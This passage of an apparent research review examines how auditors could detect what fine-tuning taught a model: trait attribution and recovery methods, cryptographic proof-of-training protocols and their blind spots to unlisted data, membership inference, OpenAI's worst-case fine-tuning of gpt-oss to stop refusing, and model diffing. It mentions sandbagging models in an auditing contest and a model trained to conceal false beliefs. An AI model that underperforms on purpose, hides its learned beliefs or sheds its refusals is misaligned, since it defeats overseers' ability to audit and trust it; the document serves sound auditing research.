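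The researchers ranked number lists in this way for three models and three animals each, then trained students on different parts of the ranking to test whether the high-scoring lists transmitted the preference. EK-FAC worked well for the dog preference in Qwen2.5-3B. Training on the top 30% of the lists had as much effect as training on the whole dataset, and students trained only on the lowest-ranked lists chose dogs less often than the original model did. For elephants in the same model, the ranking separated the lists much less clearly.

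The results were worse on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, where every method was close to useless for ranking whole lists, except with dogs. EK-FAC did no better than chance in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. It was more consistent when it scored single tokens and the researchers excluded the worst ones from training, probably because the signal is in a small share of tokens scattered over many lists. Weckbecker and colleagues couldn't explain why the methods worked in some cases and not in others.

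All these methods require the auditor to name the behaviour first. This is a serious limitation for hidden traits but a smaller one for capabilities, because an auditor can list worrying abilities and collect correct answers to use as $q$. Attribution is unnecessary when the content makes clear what it teaches, as with geometry problems. It might help show which of a million ordinary documents made a model better at chemistry, but the experiments on number lists give little reason to expect reliable answers.

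### Recovering the teacher's instruction

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, don't need to know the trait. They look for the instruction that would make the dataset most probable. If the teacher's true instruction was $s^*$, the average loss on its responses under a guess $s$ is

$$L(s) = H + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{s^*} \,\|\, p_s)$$

Only the second term depends on the guess. It measures how much the model's responses under the true instruction differ from its responses under the guess, and it is zero only when those responses match. With unlimited data and a perfect search, the true instruction would therefore score best.

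No one can try every possible instruction, so the method, SALVE, first uses gradient descent to find 128 vectors that work like an instruction but don't correspond to words. It puts these vectors where the instruction would normally go and asks the model to repeat its instructions. The model's replies are unreliable, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that fit the dataset best.

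The number lists came from teacher models instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Of eight existing methods, one did so in 7 runs and the others never did. When the researchers mixed the lists with unrelated data, SALVE still identified the trait as long as the mixture still changed a student model's behaviour. SALVE was less reliable when the researchers produced the trait by altering the teacher's activations instead of instructing it.

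This is the best result for identifying a hidden trait from a dataset, and the auditor doesn't need a trained student model. But all 20 runs used data that carried a trait, so they don't show how often the method would report one in ordinary data.

SALVE also found traits in datasets that did not pass those traits on to students under the usual training. Hu and colleagues suspected that the training procedure was the reason. When they added meaningless tokens to the student's prompt, or trained only the part of the model that represents individual tokens, some students that had shown no sign of the trait acquired it. What a dataset teaches therefore depends partly on the training procedure, which the dataset does not record.

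SALVE may be less suited to capabilities, because it describes a dataset's effect as an instruction. An instruction can make a model say that it loves owls, but telling it to count carefully doesn't make it good at counting. Dubiński and colleagues tried many instructions for letter counting, and the best raised the score only from 27.3% to 29.8%. SALVE might still produce a phrase about letters that alerted the auditor to the subject, but the phrase wouldn't show how much the model would improve.

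### Looking for what several datasets share

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) search for an unknown trait in the changes that training makes to a model's weights. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets from the same teacher model, each on a different task. They assume that a hidden trait will affect every student model in much the same way, while each task requires useful skills to a different degree.

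The researchers fine-tune a copy of the original model on each dataset and record the change in its weights. They take the average change $\bar\Delta$ and the matrix $S$, which describes how much the changes vary from one dataset to the next, and calculate

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

In effect, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three datasets change the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 5, 1 and 9 in the direction of a skill. The average change is larger for the skill, at 5 compared with 1. Dividing by the variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.5 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely in the trait's direction.

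Egan and colleagues tried this with nine animal preferences and ten kinds of data, including names, minerals, code and news summaries. For each kind, they calculated the direction from the other nine. They present the results as curves and give no overall success rate. In their most detailed examples, which cover owls and butterflies on five tasks, removing the direction from a student always eliminated the preference at some setting without harming its work on the task. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, so an auditor could identify the trait.

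These results are encouraging, but they come from one model with 7 billion parameters and one kind of trait. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, and Egan and colleagues recommend it only for screening. An auditor with only one fine-tuning set couldn't use it.

The method from Egan and colleagues is also poorly suited to finding capabilities. It treats skills as noise that hides the trait and suppresses whatever varies from task to task, so a gain in mathematics would mostly disappear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes another method, which identifies traits from a student's adapter without using the training data. Like STIFLE, it examines the model rather than the content of the dataset.

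### Forecasting the effect before training

One way to forecast what a dataset will teach a model before training is to use persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait. To screen a dataset, the developer runs each example through the model and ranks the examples by how strongly their activations point in that direction. Weckbecker and colleagues note that this takes less computation than attribution, but it doesn't estimate how training on an example would change the weights. The developer must also choose the trait in advance.

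Zhao and Zhong tested a related forecast for subliminal learning. They measured how an instruction, such as one to prefer emerald, changed the teacher's activations. They then added a weaker version of that change to a model that had no further training, and recorded which answers became more likely. The correlation between these shifts and what students later learned ranged from 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve experiments. A forecast based only on how the instruction changed the teacher's output probabilities did worse in every experiment, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.72.

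Both forecasts start from the teacher's instruction, which someone who receives only the finished dataset doesn't have. Gisler and colleagues suggest that recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly may work better. In the letter-counting experiment, the teacher's 11,000 everyday answers contained nothing about counting letters, but a direct test would have revealed the skill, because the teacher got 95.2% of the problems right. An auditor can run such a test only if the records name the right model.

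## Can records or cryptographic proofs show that no training data was left out?

A record of training data can show that a developer used the items it lists. To rule out 800 extra mathematics problems, an auditor has to know that the developer used nothing else, which is much harder to show. A tax inspector has the same difficulty with cash sales, since a shop's receipts can all be genuine and still leave some sales out.

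Auditors can count, sample and read only the data the developer hands over, so none of these methods can reveal examples the developer kept back.

### What ordinary records cover

GB/T 45652, the companion to China's sampling standard, has detailed rules for such records. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China released a draft in 2024 and issued the final version in April 2025. CSET found no public copy of the final text, whose rules may differ from the draft's.

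Under the draft, a company must log where its data came from. It logs the address of each website it uses. It logs the name of each dataset from another organisation and keeps the contract or licence. For data from its own users, it logs each user's identity number and keeps a record of their permission. Every example must carry its source as metadata. If an AI model wrote the example, the metadata must give the model's version and the date the company obtained the text. An auditor worried about subliminal learning would then know which model to test.

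An assessor checks the metadata of at least 100 random examples from each type of source, and all of it must be correct. This is a reasonable test for careless record-keeping. If 3% of the examples had missing or wrong metadata, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

The assessor must also verify that the source records are complete, by sampling the collected data and looking for the matching records. This can reveal data that has no record, but not data that the company never shows the assessor, because the assessor can't sample it and its absence leaves no visible gap in the records. The draft also has no test that connects the data to the finished model's weights.

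The draft is mainly a guide for companies that assess themselves, and it would probably work well for an honest one. A verifier checking a developer who might lie needs evidence that is hard to fake.

### Tying the data to the weights

Choi and colleagues look for evidence that no data was left out in the training run. In their proof-of-training-data protocol, the developer hands over the dataset, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training).

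Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every item in the dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint. The developer then combines the hashes into a seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the items, and $\circ$ joins one fingerprint to the next. The developer chooses the number $s_{\text{rand}}$, so it can repeat a run with different randomness. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it trains on the data.

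Deriving the seed from the list of training data makes it very hard to train on one dataset and afterwards find another that fits the same checkpoints. Dropping one item from the list changes the seed and therefore the order of all the training data. The developer can't secretly start from a trained model either, because the starting weights have to match the seed. But the seed doesn't rule out additions, because a developer who also trained on unlisted data would still have the right seed for the list.

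The next check relies on the fact that a language model briefly overfits to whatever it has just trained on. Its loss on recent text is lower than its loss on similar text it hasn't seen, and the difference fades as training goes on. Choi and colleagues measure this for an item $d$ and a checkpoint $W$ as

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W) - L(d, W)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the item and $\bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}$ is the average loss on data that the developer set aside. If the developer really trained on an item between two checkpoints, $M$ should jump from one to the other. In their experiments with GPT-2, memorisation of each stretch of data was highest, on average, at the checkpoint immediately after it. They found the same pattern in the Pythia models, where it was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million.

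To check the order of the data, the verifier samples items listed for one stretch of training and counts how many jumped by more than the median for the whole dataset. If the list is false, about half should, and 60 or more out of 100 would do so by chance only about 3% of the time.

The same measurement also gives an upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer skipped. By definition, 10% of the held-out items have jumps in the lowest tenth for held-out data. Suppose only 1% of the items used in training have jumps that low. If the developer skipped half of a stretch, 5.5% of its items would have jumps that low, and dividing 5.5% by 10% gives an upper limit of 55% skipped. With no skipping, the limit would be 10%. In the GPT-2 experiments, this method reliably distinguished complete stretches from incomplete ones, even when only 5% was missing, and the verifier had to test only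 1% of the data.

These memorisation tests are cheap. Together with the seed check, they add about 1.3% to the cost of the original training.

### How large an addition the checks can catch

The memorisation tests do not detect unlisted data, because the verifier needs an item to calculate the model's loss on it. When Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on extra, unlisted data, the tests showed no difference.

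Unlisted data does affect the weights, however. The verifier can measure how far the weights moved between each pair of checkpoints and look for unusually large changes. To investigate one, the verifier starts from the earlier checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the listed data, and compares the result $\hat{W}_i$ with the checkpoint $W_i$ that the developer reported:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\big)} < \epsilon$$

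The ratio is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance that training moved the weights. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the ratio is 0.05. The tolerance $\epsilon$ has to allow for hardware noise.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They then added unlisted data to one segment. In one version they added 50% more text of the same kind, and in another 5% computer code. Both additions produced a visible spike in the weight changes, and re-running the segment confirmed that data had been added.

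The table compares these additions with the 817 LIMO examples, again at an assumed 10,000 tokens each. The token counts and shares are arithmetic.

| Unlisted data in one segment | Tokens | Share of the segment's listed data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text, GPT-2 run | 246 million | 50% | Caught |
| Computer code, GPT-2 run | 25 million | 5% | Caught |
| LIMO examples, GPT-2 run | 8.2 million | 1.7% | Not tested |
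| LIMO examples, 15-trillion-token run in 18 segments | 8.2 million | 0.001% | Not tested, but almost certainly missed |

The smallest addition in these tests was therefore about three times the size of the LIMO dataset, in a training run about 1,700 times smaller than a modern one. Smaller segments would help, but the developer would need to save about 92,000 checkpoints for the LIMO examples to make up 5% of a segment in the modern run.

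The verifier also has to re-run the right segment. If the addition affects many segments, a few random re-runs will probably find it. If it affects only one of 18, re-running two at random repeats 11% of the original training and has an 11% chance of including the right one. The verifier is supposed to find that segment by looking for a spike in weight changes, but a small enough addition won't produce a visible spike. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest addition in a small number of segments, and that they might miss a larger one disguised in certain ways. They present the protocol as a first proposal and don't prove that it is secure.

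Omitted data would be easier to detect if the developer declared the fine-tuning as a separate stage. An extra 800 examples are undetectable among trillions of tokens, but they would double a declared set of 800. The protocol allows a developer to calculate a new seed for each new dataset and continue training. However, the addition experiments used a model trained from scratch, so it's uncertain how well the checks would work on a short fine-tuning run. The overfitting signal also appears weaker towards the end of training, when each update changes the weights less. The developer could also choose not to declare the stage.

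In practice, the verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the original run, which may be impossible if the developer used a specialised system. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run a suspicious segment itself, saving checkpoints more often, so that the verifier only has to re-run a short piece.

### Why the protocol doesn't fit reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol. The developer has to calculate the seed from the data before training, but most of the text for reinforcement learning doesn't exist until the model generates it during training.

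A developer could instead commit to the list of problems. In the run on the sail problem, that list has one item and so only one possible order, which means the commitment would reveal almost nothing about the 1.9 million answers the model trained on. The extension to new datasets doesn't solve this, because each dataset must be large enough that nobody could search through its possible orders, and the developer must have the whole dataset before training on it starts.

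The developer could save the rollouts and let a verifier re-run the updates on them. But the verifier would also have to confirm that the model generated them and that the reward program scored them as claimed. Otherwise the developer could add worked solutions from elsewhere, and the re-run would still match.

### Proving every step of a fine-tune

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to show that a finished adapter was trained from a particular public model, by a stated procedure, using only examples from a dataset that the developer had committed to.

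To commit to the dataset, the developer hashes each example together with its source and licence, producing a short fingerprint. The developer then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left, forming a Merkle tree. Publishing the last fingerprint reveals nothing readable about the data, but the developer can no longer change an example without changing that fingerprint. With 200,000 examples, about 18 fingerprints are enough to show that a given example belongs to the tree.

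At each training step, the developer proves that the batch came from the tree and that the new weights follow from the old ones, within a small numerical tolerance. Each proof contains hashes of the weights before and after the step, so the proofs form a chain from the starting model to the finished one. The developer then combines all the proofs into one file of about 4 megabytes.

For that run, the proof shows that no training data was left out. Choi and colleagues' verifier re-runs only a few segments, so it can miss a small addition, but a single unlisted example should make this proof fail at the step where the developer used it. As a test, Akgül and colleagues secretly changed training settings such as the learning rate, and the proofs failed immediately.

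Proving one training step on examples of up to 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds with a small adapter and 31.2 seconds with one twice the size, on a server with two to four high-end graphics processors. One pass through 200,000 examples, at 64 per step, takes about 3,100 steps, so proving them one after another with the smaller adapter would take about 15 hours. Verifying the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop. The proof requires simplified arithmetic, which made the trained model slightly worse at predicting text.

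These figures are self-reported, and the description of the experiments doesn't give the language model's size, so it is hard to estimate how much computation a proof would take for LIMO's 32-billion-parameter model. Long examples would add to it, because doubling the length to 4,096 tokens made each step take 2.4 times as long to prove, and LIMO's examples could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Akgül and colleagues restrict the method mainly to adapters. They consider full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, still computationally demanding to prove, and don't claim that their method is ready for it.

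The proof covers only the training between the starting model and the finished adapter. If someone had already fine-tuned the starting model on the 800 problems, a proof for the next fine-tune would still be valid, and its dataset wouldn't include the problems. The same is true if someone fine-tunes the model on them afterwards. A verifier with access to the weights in use can detect the later change by hashing them and comparing the result with the end of the chain, but can't do this without that access.

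The proof also hides the examples, so an auditor can know that the dataset is complete without knowing what is in it. Akgül and colleagues partly address this by letting the developer prove that the run stayed within quotas, for example that no more than 5% of the examples were medical. These quotas rely on the labels in the committed dataset, so a chemistry problem labelled as general text would count as general text. To check the labels, an auditor has to read the examples, and can then use the hashes to confirm that they are the ones the proof covers.

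### Proving where a dataset came from

Proving every training step takes a lot of computation, so Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (*ZKPROV*, 2025) try to prove a model's link to a dataset without proving the training. An authority, such as a hospital's data office, signs a description of an approved dataset. The company that fine-tunes the model then proves that it has a valid signature, has correctly calculated the difference between the original and new weights, and has combined this difference with numbers derived from its commitment to the signed description. A user who asks the model a question gets the proof with the answer.

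They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, which they fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. They report proof times of 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on an ordinary laptop. But the paper gives the same times, down to a hundredth of a millisecond, for 8, 16 and 32 layers of the model as for one, two and three datasets, so at least one set of results is probably a mistake. A comparison with other systems also lists a proof time of 122 seconds for the same method. The amount of computation the method needs is therefore uncertain, though probably modest.

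The larger problem is that the proof doesn't include the training, so it apparently doesn't show that the change in weights came from the approved dataset. Namazi and colleagues describe it as a statistical guarantee that the model couldn't have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data, but their formal definition of a forgery covers only proofs that use a description the authority never signed. A company that had a valid signature and also trained on 800 unlisted problems would not count as a forger. Namazi and colleagues suggest adding a separate proof of training, which would bring back the overhead they wanted to avoid.

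### Testing the model for a suspect item

An auditor who has only the finished model can try membership inference, which tests whether a given item was in the training data. The simplest version relies on a model's tendency to have a lower loss on text it has trained on, as does Choi and colleagues' memorisation test.

Without checkpoints, this clue is much weaker. A verifier who has them can look for a sudden jump in how well the model predicts an item just after it was supposedly trained on it. Someone with only the finished model has to test it after much of that effect has faded, and must also work out whether the loss is low because the model trained on the text or because the text is easy to predict. For example, any good mathematics model will predict a standard solution to a geometry problem fairly well, even if it never trained on that solution.

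Akgül and colleagues conclude from earlier research, not their own measurements, that membership inference can't reliably confirm or rule out that a particular record was used in training, especially with large models. They cite this as a reason to commit to the training data in advance.

Even a perfect test of whether a model was trained on a given item couldn't show that no data was left out, because the auditor has to supply the item. If the 800 problems came from old competition papers, the auditor might guess this and test them. But a positive result wouldn't show when the model was trained on them, and they could easily have been in its pre-training data, as some MATH500 problems very likely were for Qwen. If the developer had commissioned new problems, the auditor wouldn't have them to test.

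Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to guess whether a model was trained on particular data. The answers from the sail run existed only within that run, and a model tends to assign a high probability to its own answers whether or not it has trained on them.

### Keeping track of the chips and the weights

A proof about one training run is good evidence about a model only if nobody could have changed the weights outside that run. One way to ensure this is to account for all the hardware that could have done other training.

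Small fine-tunes make that very hard. Restoring the protein model's skill with viral proteins took at most 20 hours on one H100, which is about one part in 4.4 million of the yearly capacity of a data centre with 10,000 of these chips. Even a perfect log for the data centre wouldn't cover a chip rented elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues list verifying what chips are computing as an open problem in AI governance, and warn that monitoring chip use could expose legitimate users to unreasonable surveillance.

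Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area that can sign a statement of which program it is running. Akgül and colleagues ran their training software in one, which increased the running time by 3% to 6%. The signature shows that the approved program ran on that machine, but it doesn't cover any other machines the developer may have.

Controlling the weights may be more practical, since nobody can fine-tune a model without a copy of them. Choi and colleagues suggest running their checks on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust, in order to protect the developer's secrets. If that cluster also held the only copy of the weights, any further training would have to happen there, and the verifier could require a record of it.

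Without such a cluster, the developer could extend the chain of hashes. Each new fine-tune would start from the weights where the previous proof ended, and the last hash would have to match the model in use, including any adapter. An undeclared fine-tune would then cause a mismatch. But it is difficult to prove which weights produced the answers that customers receive. Cryptographic proofs can show this, but in Namazi and colleagues' comparison, a system designed for language models took 620 seconds to generate a single proof, far too slow for a chatbot.

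If a developer releases the weights publicly, the chain can cover only the official version. Anyone who downloads a copy can fine-tune it on 800 problems without adding anything to the chain.

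## Can comparing the model before and after fine-tuning reveal the change?

If a developer leaves 800 problems out of the records but training on them changed the model, the change is still in the weights. An auditor with the versions from before and after fine-tuning would see immediately that the weights differ, but finding out what the difference does is hard. The auditor can test what each version can do, or use model diffing, which compares their internal workings. Neither method requires the training data.

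### Choosing a test that can show the change

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on competition geometry, and an auditor gives both versions a general exam of 1,000 questions, 20 of them on geometry. The table shows correct answers, with invented numbers:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General exam, 1,000 questions | 700 | 700 |
| Its 20 geometry questions | 6 | 16 |
| Its other 980 questions | 694 | 684 |
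| Separate geometry test, 200 questions | 60 | 160 |

The general score is 70% before and after fine-tuning, because ten losses elsewhere cancel the ten gains in geometry. Without those losses, it would have risen by one point, which is still less than the exam's standard error of about 1.4 points. The score on the separate test rises from 30% to 80%, far too much to be chance.

To run that test, the auditor has to suspect geometry in advance or test many narrow skills. Testing many skills produces false alarms. If 100 tests each have a 5% false positive rate, they will flag about five skills in a model that hasn't changed.

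In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it was about to publish, to stop refusing unsafe requests. They report that this training can bring refusals close to 0% while the model keeps its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA. An auditor who compared the model before and after training using only GPQA could have missed the change.

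### Drawing out what the model can do

A model may also score low on the right test even though it has the ability. It may refuse to answer or fail to put its answer in the expected form. It may also have learned to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which an auditing team examined five models, two of which underperformed on particular tasks. The team classified only one of the five correctly.

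In a serious test, the auditor therefore tries to draw out the ability with better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and, if necessary, some fine-tuning on the task. The auditor has to make the same effort with both versions. Otherwise, the comparison may exaggerate the change, as it did when Li and colleagues sampled answers from their trained and untrained models in different ways.

However, fine-tuning both versions measures what each model can be trained to do, which can obscure what the developer changed. If an auditor trained both the starting and finished models from the *LIMO* experiment on the 817 examples, the starting model would presumably catch up, and the two would score about the same. Those scores would correctly show that anyone with the original model could easily reach this level, but not that the developer had already done so. To see that change, the auditor also needs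 to compare the models' scores without the extra training.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss used fine-tuning for the second purpose, to estimate how dangerous the model could become if someone else trained it further after release.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They played this role in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to use a web browser, on a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data, and trained it not to refuse. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, held back the professional-level puzzles for testing, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

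Scores rose substantially on many biology tests. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model remained below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for this task. Most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and from browser access.

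In cybersecurity, the gains were too small to distinguish from noise. The original model never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and many failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Without hints, every model scored 0% on simulated networks, where an attacker must chain several steps. Supervised fine-tuning and the methods tested for choosing among several attempts each added at most four percentage points.

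OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a model it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two were about equal on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

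### How bad is the worst case?

A test like this can prove that a certain level is reachable, but not that nobody will do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that they gave the model only basic tools, and that further pre-training on biology might add more than reinforcement learning did. They didn't expect dramatic gains, because the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Similarly, finished models improved much less than base models in the one-problem experiments.

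Some of the study's flaws make its estimate of the risk more cautious. The researchers didn't fine-tune other companies' open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. One of the most urgent recommendations was to report how many failures were refusals and how many came from a lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing.

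METR remained dissatisfied with how OpenAI decides that a model is High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores but can't tell what result would have stopped the release. The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days and did not ask METR to consider an actor with more resources, such as a biology company that retrained the model heavily and published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

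### Tests since gpt-oss

Few developers have done anything as thorough. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none.

Newer open models are also more capable, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss doesn't carry over to them. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the models' safeguards was trivial and cheap. She adds that it is still very hard to test whether a model would help someone through the whole process of making a weapon, most of which takes place outside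 the model.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how a tester can separate ability from willingness in a closed model. OpenAI supplied variants of the model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes in ability compared with earlier models and no distinct jump. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every one. These comparisons show what the safeguards blocked, but not what further training could add.

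*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. But testers have no agreed way to know when they have tried hard enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

### Reading the difference on unrelated text

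All these tests require someone to choose the skill in advance. Model diffing might remove that requirement by revealing what the fine-tuning was about.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave an original model and its fine-tuned version the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers took the activations from the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text, subtracted the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged:

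$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_n)\Big)$$

Here $h_j(x_n)$ stands for the activations at token $j$ of text $x_n$, and $N$ is 10,000. The texts are unrelated, so averaging should cancel whatever depends on a particular text and leave the shift that the fine-tuned model shows on any text.

Researchers translated the shift into words in two main ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, then looked at which words the model predicted. Second, they added an exaggerated version of the shift while the model was writing. They tried the second method on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

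To measure how useful these clues are, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent described what the fine-tuning was about, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters: 20 had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats.

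| What the agent had | Broad subject right (grade 2 or more) | Most details right (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Clues and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Clues only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no clues | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the love of cats from the clues alone. This is an advantage over a content audit, because nobody could have found that trait by reading the number lists. But every test model had an unusual fine-tune to find, so the tests behind the 91% figure could not measure a false positive rate.

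### When the training data is more varied

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss a little by shifting its activations toward cakes on all text, even text about football. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the shifted part of the activations with the original model's. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

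A model is less likely to learn such a shift when its training data is more varied. The researchers trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts and added different amounts of ordinary text. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. The extra text also made the models learn the false facts less well, though the loss was small for two of the three models.

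The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to narrow fine-tuning, and they warn that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to interpret. A commercial developer who adds 800 mathematics problems to a large, varied fine-tuning set is much closer to doing broad fine-tuning, which is harder to detect this way.

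Kocher and colleagues handle mixed data better with a simpler method. Before choosing its next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, they calculate

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(x)$$

which is the fine-tuned model's score minus the original's. At each position in a collection of ordinary text, they record the tokens whose scores rose the most, then count how often each token appears in these lists. They recommend 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and the top 100 tokens at each position. With a vocabulary of 100,000, an average token would appear about 30 times in the 30,000 lists. If fine-tuning on recipes makes the word "cake" slightly more likely everywhere, it could appear thousands of times, even if the model never writes the word.

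This method found more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. It was also tested on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had given 52 false beliefs about how AI systems are graded, then trained to conceal them. The words that came up most often matched at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate.

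Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know where to start asking questions, but not what the model believed about it. The choice of text also matters. Kocher and colleagues found a belief about colour words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

Other tools may show apparent changes in the model that are actually produced by the tool. One such tool, the crosscoder, learns a single list of features that describes the activations of both models, and a feature that only one model uses counts as a change. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which a pattern seemed to distinguish the features exclusive to each model. The pattern appeared when the list was short and disappeared when the list was longer and there were fewer real features to describe.

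### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

Most of the narrow test models learned from example texts. Reinforcement learning may leave less for a before-and-after comparison to find, because it may not teach the model a new subject.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tried to rebuild the difference between a base model and its reasoning version from parts the base model already had: directions in its activations that trigger particular kinds of reasoning step, and rules about when to use them. This recovered about 76% of the performance on average for four models trained by reinforcement learning. It recovered far less for models fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, which suggests that those models had learned something the base model lacked.

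*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly refined reasoning patterns from pre-training, and observed no new ones. Similarly, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that training small models to play noughts and crosses neither added nor removed information about the concepts it tested for, but changed which of them dominated in the middle layers. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the study tested for only seven concepts, so it could have missed others.

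If this holds for larger models, an auditor may find no new knowledge in a model like the one trained on the sail problem, even though the model's score has doubled. The visible change might look trivial, like the opening "Alright" in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Comparing token scores could well pick out that word, but an auditor would have no obvious reason to connect it with mathematics.

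### From the subject to the size of the gain

Identifying the right subject also wouldn't show the auditor how much the model had improved. The readable-traces experiment used models trained on false facts, bad advice, a preference and a word game, none of which is a measured gain in skill. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which turns the differences into plain sentences, also used models trained on the word game and on bad advice, and leaves broader fine-tunes to future work.

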